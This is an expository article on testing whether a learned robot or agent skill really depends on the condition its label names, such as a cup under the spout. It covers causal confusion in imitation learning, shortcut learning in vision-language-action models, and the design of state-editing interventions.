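# Testing whether a learned skill depends on the precondition its label names

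## Skills, their labels and their preconditions

A robot or software agent that learns from human demonstrations often acts through reusable stretches of behaviour called skills. People give skills readable labels, some of which include a condition, such as "pour when a cup is under the spout". This label describes both what the robot does and when it does it. The "when" is a claim about a neural network, and it can be wrong. The network may tilt the pot because a cup is there, or because the arm has come to rest at the height where the demonstrators always poured. In the second case, the robot is just as likely to pour onto an empty counter.

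An experimenter tests a skill's label by changing the condition it names, or something that accompanied that condition in training, and checking whether the behaviour changes too. Researchers have run such tests on game-playing agents, robot policies and agents built on language models. The tests draw on a few ideas from robot learning and automated planning, where "precondition" has several senses.

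### Policies and demonstrations

A policy is a function, today usually a neural network, that maps what an agent observes to what it does. Kroemer, Niekum and Konidaris (2020), in *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation*, write a deterministic policy as π: S → A, a mapping from states to actions; a stochastic policy gives each available action a probability in each state. Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to learn a policy from people. Each demonstration yields pairs (sᵢ, aᵢ), a situation and the action the demonstrator took in it, and a supervised learning algorithm trains the network to predict the action from the situation. The training score measures only how closely the predictions match the demonstrated actions and includes no term for the reasons behind them.

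A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor actions. Developers commonly train VLAs by behavioural cloning on large collections of robot recordings. Whatever the network has learned about cups is spread across its weights, so there is no "cup under spout" variable for an engineer to inspect.

### A skill as an option

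The standard formal account of a skill comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined an "option" as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. The initiation set I contains the states in which the agent may start the option. While the option runs, the agent draws its actions from the policy π. After each action, the option either ends, with the probability that the termination condition β assigns to the new state, or continues with another action from π. In their example, an option named open-the-door, the policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it. The option ends once the door is open, and its initiation set contains only states in which a door is present.

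Membership in I only makes an option available. A higher-level policy chooses among the available options, and it may well not choose open-the-door even when the robot is standing in front of a door.

The initiation set I also limits the states for which the policy π must be defined. If an option can continue only in states where it could also have started, π "need only be defined over I". Sutton and colleagues give the example of a mobile robot that docks with its battery charger. An engineer might write the docking policy only for states in which the charger is within sight, and set β to 1 everywhere else so that the option ends once the charger is out of view. This saves effort when the controller is handcrafted, but a neural network returns an action for any input of the right shape, including a picture of an empty counter. The framework does not specify what that action should be. It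 puts the condition for starting the skill in I and does not require π to represent that condition as well.

Suppose a person steers a robot arm holding a coffee pot through a few hundred pours, and its developers train one skill on the recordings and label it "pour when a cup is under the spout". The named condition is that a cup is under the spout. A correlate is any other feature that accompanied this condition in the recordings and that the policy could use in its place, such as the height of the wrist or the tray on which the cups always stood.

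### Preconditions in planning

Planning research has an older way of writing down when an action applies. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) presents a problem solver for robots that move about and rearrange objects. Each of its operators has a name with parameters, a precondition, and effects. The effects are an add list of statements that become true and a delete list of statements that the planner can no longer assume are true. For instance, the operator push(u, x, y) models a robot pushing object u from x to y, and its precondition is that the robot and the object are both at x.

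*From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) includes an operator, OpenDoor, with two preconditions, DoorUnlocked and DoorClosed. It deletes DoorClosed and adds nothing. If s is the set of currently true statements, an operator with preconditions P, add effects E⁺ and delete effects E⁻ applies only when P ⊆ s, and it changes s to (s \ E⁻) ∪ E⁺. An operator for the coffee robot might have the preconditions Holding(pot) and UnderSpout(cup) and the add effect CupFilled(cup).

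Nilsson and Fikes distinguished an operator from its associated routine. The planner applies operators to a model of the world while it searches for a plan; the routine is the program that later moves the robot. The precondition belongs to the operator. In 1970 a programmer also wrote the routine and could check it against the operator by reading both. When the routine is a network trained on demonstrations, reading them is no longer enough to check that they match.

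For Konidaris and colleagues, a symbol like UnderSpout names both a test that the robot can run and the set of states that pass it. They call the link between the symbol and those states its grounding. A grounded skill, by contrast, is one whose behaviour depends on its named condition and hardly changes when only the correlates change. A robot might have a grounded symbol without a grounded skill if, for example, it detects cups under spouts perfectly but its pouring policy ignores cups entirely.

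### Four meanings of "precondition"

Someone who asks for the precondition of the pouring skill could be asking for any of four sets of states.

A skill's precondition can mean the set of states in which the demonstrators used the skill. Silver, Athalye and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning*, compute preconditions from these states. They cut simulated robot demonstrations into segments, group the segments that have the same effect, and keep every statement about the objects involved that was true at the start of every segment in a group. This procedure cannot distinguish conditions the skill needs from conditions that happened to hold in every demonstration. When they added irrelevant predicates with a fixed truth value to a block-placing task, the ones that were always true became extra preconditions in the learned operators, with no apparent effect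 on how many tasks the robot solved. Similarly, if every demonstrated pour took place on a tray and the planner had a predicate for this, OnTray(cup) would become a precondition for pouring.

A precondition can also mean the set of states in which the skill succeeds. Kroemer and colleagues explain how a robot can learn this set. It fixes the outcome it wants, executes the skill from many starting states, marks each state as a positive or negative example depending on whether that outcome followed, and trains a classifier on the examples. A person can say where a skill should work, but where it actually works depends on what the robot can do. They also treat most affordances, the actions that an object makes possible, as partial preconditions, which determine the outcome only when the other necessary conditions hold. For example, "a cup is under the spout" is a partial precondition for pouring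 coffee, because the pot must also contain coffee and the cup must be upright with room left.

A planner permits a skill wherever the operator's preconditions hold, but its predicates may not distinguish the states in which the skill works. In the coffee-making task of Silver and colleagues, the robot sometimes has to rotate the pot before it can grasp the handle, but no predicate records the pot's orientation. The planner's first plan leaves out the rotation, so it fails whenever the handle is out of reach. Their system handles this by trying further plans. Preconditions written by hand can also be too loose. In the same task, the planner created about 67 search nodes on average with the manually designed skills, against 54 with the learned ones, and the researchers partly blame "overly general preconditions" in the manual skills for the difference.

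The last set consists of the states to which the policy itself responds, those in which the network tilts the pot when given control. The policies of Silver and colleagues receive a target state and numerical features of the objects involved, such as their positions, but not the predicates from which the preconditions are built. The researchers describe a contract between the parts of a skill, under which the policy's actions should lead to the target wherever the preconditions hold. The contract does not cover other states, and because the system starts a skill only when its preconditions hold, ordinary operation does not show what the policy would do in them.

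A few scenes show how far the four can differ for the coffee robot. Suppose the demonstrators poured only into mugs on a tray, always with the wrist at the same height.

- A glass bowl stands under the spout. Nobody demonstrated this, and the planner forbids it because a bowl is not a cup, but the arm could fill the bowl without trouble.
- A mug stands under the spout upside down. The planner's test checks position only, so it permits the pour, and the coffee runs over the counter.
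- The tray is empty. No demonstrator poured here, no pour could succeed, and the planner refuses. The policy, if someone hands it control with the wrist at the usual height, pours.
- A mug stands under the spout on the bare counter. The planner permits the pour and the arm is capable of it. The policy keeps the pot level, because there is no tray.

A tally of successful pours would reveal the problem with the upturned mug, but not the one with the empty tray as long as the planner kept the policy from running there. Testing a label means testing the policy's own response, which requires an intervention, where the experimenter sets a feature of the scene or the input instead of waiting for it to occur. A skill depends on the named condition to the extent that its behaviour changes when that condition changes and the correlates stay fixed.

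### Where labels come from

How much a label can be trusted before any test depends on how the skill came by it. There are three routes.

Developers can feed the label to the policy as an input during training, which is how a VLA receives instructions. The words "pour when a cup is under the spout", for example, accompany every image in the relevant recordings. This guarantees that the network had access to the words and that they were paired with pouring. An experimenter can also change the sentence while keeping the scene the same. Whether the network uses the clause after "when" remains unknown. If no other instruction in the collection begins with "pour", the first word is enough to predict the behaviour. Instructions also leave some conditions unstated. "Stir the soup", an example from Kroemer and colleagues, may require the robot to pick up a spoon first, so a reader sometimes has to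 supply the condition.

A label can also begin as a rule for dividing demonstrations into segments. Silver and colleagues start a new segment whenever a contact-related statement becomes true or false, for example when the gripper closes on the pot or a cup becomes full. This guarantees that each segment used to train a skill began in a state where the listed preconditions held and ended with the listed effects. The training data therefore contain no examples from which the network could have learned not to act when a precondition fails.

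The cutting rule can also give a skill a precondition that a reader would not expect. In the coffee task, the pot arriving over a cup does not count as a contact event, so a single segment covers both carrying the pot over and pouring. One of the resulting pouring skills, "Move from above no cup to pour into a cup", therefore starts when no cup is under the spout.

Accidents in the demonstrations can also become skills. In another of their tasks, where a robot presses buttons directly or with a stick, the robot occasionally happened to be above a second button while the stick pressed the first, and the procedure made a separate skill out of this coincidence. The researchers normally discard skills that account for under 1 percent of the segments. When they switched this filter off, the share of tasks solved fell from 83.6 to 23.8 percent. Skills with different labels may also behave the same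 way. Kroemer and colleagues report that some methods separate reaching from pushing because only pushing moves an object, even where the two policies are similar or identical.

The third route is a post-hoc label, a name given after the skill is learned. Many methods group stretches of demonstration by statistical similarity and return unnamed skills, and a person or a model then looks at each group and describes it. The label is only guaranteed to fit the material its author looked at. Silver and colleagues wrote descriptions such as "Pick up the coffee pot" after inspecting the syntax of the learned operators, and offered them as evidence that the operators are interpretable. The descriptions are good evidence of that, but they are not evidence about the networks that do the picking up. Someone who watches fifty videos of pouring, each with a mug and a tray in it, has no better basis for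 writing "when a cup is under the spout" than for writing "when the tray is in place".

### What would make a label false

"Pour when a cup is under the spout" can mean that the robot pours only when a cup is there, which is how a planner treats a precondition, or that it pours whenever a cup is there. Removing the cup tests the first reading, and adding a cup where there was none tests the second. The second test works only if the skill is already running, because an agent in a skill's initiation set may start the skill but doesn't have to.

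On the first reading, the label is false of the policy if the pouring continues unchanged when the experimenter removes the cup but leaves the wrist, the tray and the instruction as they were. If removing the cup stops the pouring but removing the tray also stops it, the label is incomplete, because the policy also depends on a condition that the label doesn't mention.

The label can be true even if the policy spills coffee, because the policy may respond to the cup but aim badly. If the machine refuses to pour when the tray is empty, the refusal may come from a gate, a component outside the policy that checks the precondition and decides whether the skill may start. The label then describes the machine as a whole but may be false of the network inside it.

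Many results will fall between full dependence on the precondition and none. Suppose the arm pours in 95 of 100 trials with the cup in place and in 60 of 100 without it. The cup affects the policy, but the arm still pours in most trials without it. To call the label true or false, testers have to decide before the trials how large a drop would count as dependence.

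## Why demonstrations do not reveal which condition a policy uses

Developers usually check a cloned policy on held-out demonstrations, which are recordings not used in training. Predicting the demonstrators' actions accurately on these recordings doesn't show that the policy uses the condition its label names, because a correlate of that condition can predict the actions just as well. The recordings may also contain no cases where the named condition is false, in which case they provide no evidence of what the policy would do when it is.

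### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the first problem with a driving example. Two networks with the same architecture learn to drive from the same recordings. Network A receives an image of the windshield and the dashboard, and network B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. An indicator light on the dashboard comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Both networks reach a low training loss, but on the road B drives well and A does not, because A has learned to brake only when the light is on.

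The light is a good predictor because braking lasts longer than one video frame, so in most frames where the driver is braking, the light is already on. A network that relies on it gets only the first frame of each stop wrong. Once A is in control, though, the light stays off until A brakes, and A doesn't brake until the light is on. Held-out recordings don't reveal this fault because the human was driving in those too, so the light follows her braking just as it did in training.

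De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, and later papers mostly say causal confusion. They explain it with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Let Xᵗ = [X₁ᵗ, …, Xₙᵗ] be the features that the agent observes at time t, and Aᵗ the expert's action. Some features have an arrow to Aᵗ, and the rest, called nuisance variables, don't influence it. The previous state and action, Zᵗ = [Xᵗ⁻¹, Aᵗ⁻¹], influence all the features, so Zᵗ is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate when neither affects the other. In the car, Zᵗ determines both whether the light is on and how close the pedestrian now is, and the pedestrian's position determines whether the driver brakes.

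In the recordings, Zᵗ always contains the expert's last action. When the network drives, Zᵗ contains the network's own last action instead, so the correlation between the brake light and the correct action can disappear, while the true causes still determine that action. To be robust to this change, a policy has to match p(Aᵗ | do(Xᵗ)), the distribution of the expert's actions when someone sets the features from outside. For example, switching the brake light on by hand would show that the expert driver ignores it.

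### Why statistics on the recordings do not help

Algorithms exist for finding the arrows from the recordings. For the graph above, the test is whether a feature still carries information about the expert's action once Zᵗ is known. If it does, it should be a cause. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar, a simulated task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They first added the previous action to the inputs.

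| Input | Information about the expert's action (bits) | The same, once the previous state and action are known |
|---|---|---|
| First true cause | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Second true cause | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Previous action (nuisance) | 0.654 | 0.027 |

In the first column, the nuisance variable looks more important than one of the real causes. In the second, none of the three variables looks like a cause, and the nuisance variable scores highest. The test fails because the simulator is deterministic. The previous state and action fix the present state exactly, so observing the present state adds no information, even though the expert acts on it. The same is true of features that never change, such as the frame of the car or a goal that stays constant through a task. Because such features are common in imitation learning, the researchers conclude that finding the causes requires active intervention.

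### More information, worse control

To measure the damage, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of policies on MountainCar, on Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and on the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the CONFOUNDED condition, the input included the previous action, which appeared in the Atari games as a small number in a corner of the screen. In the ORIGINAL condition, random noise replaced the previous action in MountainCar and Hopper, and the Atari images were unchanged. Both policies in each pair had the same architecture and learned from the same demonstrations, which came from agents trained by reinforcement learning.

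All the policies reached near-zero validation error on held-out expert data. With more demonstrations, the ORIGINAL policies approached the expert's score, while the CONFOUNDED policies needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, the CONFOUNDED policy had the lower validation loss but scored worse when it played, so choosing by validation loss would have selected the one that played worse.

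De Haan and colleagues planted these nuisance variables themselves. For a more natural case, they reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained two driving policies in the video game GTA V using overhead images. Only one policy also received the car's past positions. That policy had lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on held-out data (0.834 against 0.989), but it drove worse. It covered a distance of 144.92 against 268.95 for the policy without the history, and averaged 2.94 interventions against 1.30 and 6.49 collisions against 3.38. The collision counts vary a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 5.72 with the history and 2.55 without it, but the policy with the history also did worse on the other two driving measures. De Haan and colleagues read this as strong evidence of causal misidentification. The results fit that account well, although they don't show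 which part of the history misled the policy.

### Choosing the inputs by experiment

The remedy de Haan and colleagues propose has two stages. In the first, they train a single network to act on every possible subset of the inputs. A vector G of n zeros and ones says which inputs are switched on, so there are 2ⁿ candidate subsets, each standing for one hypothesis about what the expert used. The policy for a given subset is

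π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G]),

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, which sets the excluded inputs to zero. The network f also receives G itself, so it can tell an input that is really zero from one that is switched off. During training, each example comes with a randomly drawn G, and the network learns to predict the expert's action from whatever remains.

The second stage picks the subset, and there are two ways to do it.

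- With trial runs, the researchers draw a subset, let its policy act for a whole episode and record the total reward. They fit a linear model that gives each input a weight according to how much it seems to help, draw the next subset with a preference for high-scoring inputs, and repeat.
- With expert queries, they collect states by running the mixture of policies and select those where the policies for different subsets disagree most. The expert says what to do in these states, and the subset whose policy best matches the answers wins.

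The linear model makes it practical to search over subsets of the input features. The version of Pong tested had 30 features, which form over a billion subsets, but the model needs only about one weight per feature.

On MountainCar and Hopper, trial runs brought the policies close to ORIGINAL performance within tens of episodes, and the researchers verified that the procedure had selected the true causes and dropped the previous action. For the Atari games, they first compressed each image with a variational autoencoder, a network trained to describe an image in a few numbers and rebuild it from them. The compression itself lowered performance somewhat. The method matched an ORIGINAL policy with the same compression on Pong and UpNDown, and narrowed the gap on Enduro. Expert queries were ineffective on the Atari games but helped on MountainCar and Hopper, where they needed far fewer queries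 than DAgger, a standard method that asks the expert about states the learner reaches.

The method works best when each input describes one thing. When the researchers rotated the MountainCar inputs so that every number mixed causes with the nuisance variable, the reward fell from −140 to −165 after 20 expert queries, and from −137 to −145 after 30 trial episodes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* that inputs need not be separated this way. They prove that the function from the expert's true inputs to the action remains identifiable even if the inputs influence each other, and they apply the subset method to features from an ordinary image network. They report that this makes a two-armed simulated robot much more robust when distracting objects disappear. Separate inputs still matter for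 testing a label, however, because if one feature mixes the cup with the tray, switching it on or off does not isolate the effect of the cup.

Trial runs also can't show which of two inputs a policy should use if the two always appear together. MountainCar avoided this problem because the nuisance variable was the policy's own last action, whose correlation with the right action could break once the policy took over. But if the coffee robot's trials always present the cup on the tray, a policy that uses only the tray earns the same reward as one that uses only the cup, so the search can't distinguish them until someone separates the cup from the tray. Even a successful search only determines which inputs the policy may use. Excluding the tray ensures that the policy ignores it, but a policy given the cup as an input may still not respond to it.

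### Setting the starting state

Both versions of the remedy require more than recordings, either a reward or an expert who answers questions. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, avoid both by having the experimenter draw each demonstration's starting state at random, for example uniformly over all possible states.

The starting state is drawn at random, which removes the influence of the shared past that correlates almost everything later in a run. For each observed feature, the algorithm looks for a variable of the starting state that is statistically related both to the feature and to one of the expert's actions over the next few steps. If it finds none, it masks the feature before training. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and with unlimited demonstrations, the algorithm never masks a feature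 the expert uses, though it may keep some that the expert ignores.

They tested it on two simulated tasks with a planted copy of the previous action. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the copy was a square whose colour ran from green to red. In Reacher, where a jointed arm reaches for a dot, the copy was a red dot that moved like a joystick. Masking clearly beat ordinary behavioural cloning on both tasks. On CartPole it did nearly as well as covering the square by hand. On Reacher a gap remained, which the researchers attribute to features the image encoder had not fully separated.

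For the coffee robot, this would mean placing the cup and tray independently before each demonstration. The tray's position would then be unrelated to when people pour, and the algorithm could drop it. The assumptions are demanding, since the experimenter must be able to set and record the state, and the expert must follow the same rule throughout the run.

### Causal confusion in newer policies

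The examples so far use small networks and mostly planted cues. Newer robot policies show related faults, but the pattern has changed in places.

One version of the brake-light problem is the copycat problem, in which a policy repeats its previous action instead of responding to the scene. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes an early remedy by Bansal and colleagues, who hid a car's past positions in half of the training examples. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the problem persists. They trained a small network to predict each action from the one before it, then compared the network's error on a policy's own runs with its error on the demonstrations. Older policies, trained by regression, were more predictable than the human demonstrators. Diffusion policies, which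 produce actions by gradually removing noise from a random sample, had the opposite fault. Their actions depended on the past far less than the demonstrators' did. Training the policies to also predict their past actions increased this dependence and improved performance. So a tester can't assume that a policy with access to its history will copy its past actions.

*BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct failure of held-out testing. In one of its simulated tasks, a robot enters a seven-digit password on buttons that change position every episode. The current image doesn't show how many digits the robot has entered, so the policy has to work out the count from earlier frames. The researchers added a training term that made the image encoder predict the correct count. Accuracy rose on unseen expert demonstrations, but on the policy's own runs it fell from 86 to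 18 percent, and the share of passwords entered correctly fell from 56 to 19 percent.

This case is difficult for anyone who trusts held-out data, because the training term specified the right condition and the network passed the usual check on it. Sobol Mark and colleagues attribute the problem to poor coverage, since near-perfect demonstrations contain few of the histories that a robot produces after a mistake. They therefore give the policy only a few key frames, such as the moments when it pressed a button, so that clumsy and smooth runs look alike. They also report that predicting past actions, as Torne and colleagues propose, helps only on some tasks.

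Correlates also enter through the way people assemble datasets. Large robot collections combine recordings from many laboratories, each with its own cameras, rooms and tasks. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, work out how strongly this links an irrelevant factor v, such as the viewpoint, to a relevant factor u, such as the object to pick up. For two equally large sub-datasets that share no viewpoints and no objects, and in which the two factors vary independently, the normalised mutual information is

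Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the entropies, in bits, of both factors in both sub-datasets. With one viewpoint and one object in each, C is 0 and Ī is 1, so the viewpoint reveals the object completely. With four equally common viewpoints and four objects in each, C is 8 and Ī drops to a third. The viewpoint still gives away which group of four the object belongs to, but no longer which object it is.

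Xing and colleagues then fine-tuned π₀, a VLA pretrained on large robot datasets, on two such batches recorded with a real arm. When they combined the viewpoint of one batch with the instruction of the other, the policy's success rate was 0.2. Its shortcut degree, which measures how far it performs the task paired with the viewpoint rather than the one instructed, was 0.6. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, the success rate rose to 0.75 and the shortcut degree fell to 0. More variety doesn't always help. When they increased the number of viewpoints in simulation from two to ten, but no two tasks shared a viewpoint, a smaller VLA's success rate on new combinations dropped to zero.

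*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment, which suggests that the problem persists unless it is addressed directly. The baseline VLA had seen one group of tasks only from the left and another only from the right. When the views were swapped, it never completed the task it was told to do and often carried out the other group's task instead, with a shortcut degree of 0.73. Mere confusion from an unfamiliar camera angle would not explain why it did the other group's task so often. Training the policy to predict a representation of the future that leaves out the viewpoint raised success to 0.58 and cut the shortcut degree to 0.05.

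Another approach is to record more than the demonstrator's actions. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) tracked where people looked while they played Atari games or drove in a simulator, and trained the policy to focus on the same places. They report larger gains over behavioural cloning than competing methods achieve. Gaze narrows the candidate conditions, but a person can look at a tray without using it to decide when to pour.

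### When the precondition never fails in the data

The training data for all these policies included at least some examples of not acting. The brake-light network, for instance, was trained on many frames in which the driver kept going. Skills trained on segmented demonstrations may have no such examples.

In *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning*, Keller, Tanneberg and Peters (2025) build a planner and its skills from the same simulated demonstrations, including a task in which a robot fills cups with tea and puts them on a tray. Their system first looks for relations between objects that stay constant for a while, such as a cup resting on a tray, and turns them into predicates. It then derives operators and preconditions much as Silver and colleagues do, except that it cuts each recording wherever any predicate changes, not only at contact events. It trains one controller per operator by behavioral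 cloning, using only that operator's segments. People name the predicates afterwards from overlaid images of the states in which each one holds.

Because no predicate changes within a segment, the preconditions hold in every single frame that a controller learns from, and not just at the start. Call the set of states where they hold P. The training loss is a sum

L(π) = Σᵢ ℓ(π(sᵢ), aᵢ), with every sᵢ in P.

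One policy might pour when a cup is there and keep the pot level otherwise, while another always pours. The two policies agree on every state summed in the loss, so their losses are equal. Held-out segments can't distinguish them either, because the developers cut those segments by the same rule. The architecture, the random initial weights and the course of training determine which of these policies, if either, the developers get. The label could therefore be true of one network and false of another trained on identical data.

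In some cases, the system's design determines whether a policy can use a condition. Keller and colleagues make learning easier by limiting each controller's input to the features that appear in its operator's effects. In another of their tasks, the robot has to open the lid of a box before it can put blocks in. If the effect of the placing skill involves only the block and the box, its controller never receives the position of the lid. An open lid could then be a correct precondition for the planner, but the controller's behaviour cannot depend on it.

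Adding the discarded frames back would supply negative examples, but they may not be useful. When no cup is under the spout in an ordinary recording, the pot is usually somewhere else and the wrist at a different height, so the network can also use those features to learn when not to pour. An informative example has the tray in place, the wrist at its usual height, no cup, and a demonstrator who holds the pot level. People rarely record this because nothing happens, so it has to be collected on purpose, like the third object that Xing and colleagues filmed from both viewpoints.

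### Wrong or only untested?

Suppose a developer trains the pouring skill only on segments that contain a cup, labels it "pour when a cup is under the spout", and runs it only in that situation. One can argue that the label isn't wrong even if the network would pour onto an empty tray, because the planner would never start the skill there. By the same argument, it doesn't matter if the docking controller of Sutton and colleagues behaves oddly when no charger is in sight.

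The network has a response to the empty tray even if nobody has observed it. The trained weights determine that response, although the demonstrations do not. If the label means that the policy pours only when a cup is there, the response makes the label true or false. A label that the developer has not tested can therefore already be wrong about the network.

The reply seems right for labels that people use to predict or explain behaviour. If the label is only an instruction to the planner, the empty tray doesn't refute it. But a developer who tells a customer that the robot "pours because it sees a cup" is making a claim about the network, which the demonstrations do not support. To support it, someone has to produce the missing case, for instance by editing the state of a game or taking the target object away from a robot.

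Even then, the network might stop because an empty tray under a tilted spout looks unlike anything in the training segments, without having learned anything specific about cups. Pouring is easier to interpret, because if the arm pours as usual with no cup there, the cup was not necessary for the behaviour, however unfamiliar the picture.

The question also matters in systems that check preconditions before they start a skill. The controllers of Keller and colleagues run until the operator's effects hold, and the procedure they describe does not recheck the preconditions during the run. If someone takes the cup away halfway through a pour, the policy is in a state that no demonstration covered, and whether the tea ends up on the table depends on how the policy responds.

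## How to design the test

An experimenter has to test the policy over an empty tray, because recordings of successful pours don't show what it does there. The experimenter first restates the label as a claim that could be disproved, then lists the correlates of the precondition and chooses a behaviour to measure. The next steps are to build matched pairs, run them, and report the result for every combination of condition and correlate.

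### Turning the label into a claim

Research on saliency maps shows most clearly why this step is needed. These are heat maps of how strongly each region of an image influences a network's output. One way to make them is to blur a patch of the image and record how much the output changes. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) surveyed how researchers used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning. In a set of 90 papers, they found 11 that drew conclusions about behaviour from the maps. They collected 46 claims from those 11 papers, 40 of which offered an explanation of what the agent was doing. Only 3 of the 46 came with further experimental evidence. For one, the researchers made more saliency maps from extra runs, and for the other two they altered objects in the image and watched how the agent responded.

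Some of the claims were unfalsifiable. One was that the agent in the submarine game Seaquest noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation would count against this. They recommend that every claim state which concepts are salient, what representation the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour results. An experimenter can then check for that behaviour.

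A skill label names a concept and a behaviour, but not the situation or the size of the effect. A testable version of "pour when a cup is under the spout" might be: "With the arm in its usual pouring position and the tray in place, the policy pours in at least 80 of 100 runs with a cup and in at most 20 of 100 without one." The experimenter fixes both thresholds before the first run.

### Listing the correlates

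The experimenter starts the list from the recordings, counting how often each feature was present when people poured and when they did not. For the coffee robot, the features that predict pouring about as well as the cup does might include the tray, the height of the wrist, the time since the start of the run and the policy's previous action. The previous action is the kind of input that caused causal misidentification in the driving example.

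Saliency maps can suggest further candidates, and Atrey and colleagues recommend them for this, but they can't show which candidate the policy relies on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the game Pong. The computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's height indicates the ball's height. Maps of a trained agent highlight the ball and both paddles, as if the agent were attending to everything relevant. But earlier experiments by Delfosse and colleagues showed that agents play worse when the opponent's paddle is hidden or moves differently, because they use it to estimate where the ball is.

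A correlate can be a piece of formatting rather than an object. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a language agent learns from factual questions, which come with an empty pair of answer tags and usually need a web search, and mathematics questions, which need Python code. When the researchers added the tags to a mathematics question, the agent called the search tool.

The list of correlates has to stay short because each one doubles the number of combinations to test. A cup and five correlates give 2⁶ = 64 combinations. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* (Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues, 2025) mentions the same number of groups for a clinical trial with six treatments, and warns that reporting every group separately may not be feasible. An experimenter can instead cross the cup with one strong candidate at a time and keep the others at their usual values,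 but the results then hold only for those values.

### Choosing what to measure

The experimenter needs to measure something the policy can do in every scene, including those without a cup, such as tilting the pot past 45 degrees within 20 seconds. The success rate that robotics papers usually report won't work, because no pour can succeed without a cup. The rate would fall to zero even for a policy that ignores cups and pours onto the counter.

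Even where success is possible, the success rate can hide differences in behaviour. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) recommends adding several other measures, statistical analysis and a description of how the robot failed. In the simulated household tasks of *RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), turning a camera by up to 6 degrees and slightly blurring the images each lowered the success rate by 18.8 percentage points. But of the runs that newly failed, 36.4 percent got stuck at the first stage of the task with the blur, compared with 19.0 percent with the turned camera.

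In *Toybox*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) tested whether an agent playing Space Invaders uses the shields that protect it from enemy fire. They removed two of the three shields to see whether the agent would spend more time behind the remaining one. They also recorded the agent's horizontal position, because the score doesn't fully describe its behaviour. The agent's preferred positions didn't appear to change in any of the tests, including one with no shields.

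For the coffee robot, the angle of the pot or the time when it starts to tilt would give more information than a yes-or-no result. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a procedure for comparing robot policies on measures like these. The procedure evaluates the evidence as results come in, which can reduce the number of runs needed.

The policy also has to perform the behaviour reliably in the unedited scene. If the arm pours in only 5 of 100 ordinary runs, removing the cup can't lower the count by more than 5. Wang and colleagues screened 16 tasks and kept the four in which their VLA succeeded in at least 12 of 20 unaltered runs. They dropped two other VLAs because those models succeeded in only 1 and 2 of 40 runs.

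### Editing the state

Atrey and colleagues edit a game's internal state, such as the positions of the ball and the bricks, and let the game's usual drawing routine turn that state into the pixels that the network receives. They argue that blurring part of the image intervenes in the wrong place, because it changes the pixels after they are drawn. The result can be an image that no state of the game would produce, and training may not have determined how the network responds to it. Changing the pixels also doesn't guarantee a change in the concept that the claim is about.

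They distinguish three types of intervention, all of which change the pixels.

| Type | Game state | Concepts of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Unchanged | Unchanged | Adding noise that misleads the network but that people can't see |
| Semantics-preserving | Changed | Unchanged | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Changed | Changed unintentionally | Moving the player to a new position |

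A "fat-hand" intervention, a term from causal modelling, is meant to change one thing but also changes something else that matters. For the coffee robot, painting a grey square over the cup in the camera image would be a distortion. Sliding the cup, tray and pot together ten centimetres to the left would be semantics-preserving, because the cup stays under the spout. Pulling the tray away with the cup still on it would be a fat-hand intervention if the experimenter wanted to remove only the tray.

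The classification depends on which concepts the experimenter cares about. Removing the cup is meant to change the named condition and leave every correlate on the list unchanged. A semantics-preserving edit instead tests whether the behaviour stays the same as long as the condition remains true.

Researchers usually train Atari agents in the Arcade Learning Environment, which doesn't let them resume a game from an arbitrary modified state. *ToyBox* (2018) therefore introduced new implementations of Atari games for testing agents. The version that Tosch and colleagues describe contains Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders. A researcher can pause a game at any point, export its state, edit it and continue from there. The copies aren't exact because the original source code isn't available, so Tosch and colleagues checked that they were close enough by training thirty agents per game in each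 environment. They found similar scores and roughly equivalent rankings.

Blüml and colleagues instead edit the memory of the original games while they run. For example, to make the Pong opponent stand still while the ball moves toward the agent, their software keeps overwriting the opponent's vertical position with the previous value. Their collection, HackAtari, has more than 224 variations of over 33 games.

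Experimenters also have to check that an edit lasts. In the original Amidar, the enemies appear to follow fixed loops stored in a lookup table, so a moved enemy jumps back to its loop at the next step. Tosch and colleagues replaced the table with rules that depend on the enemy's current position. Similarly, experimenters using a real robot have to check that the cup has left the view of every camera, including one on the wrist.

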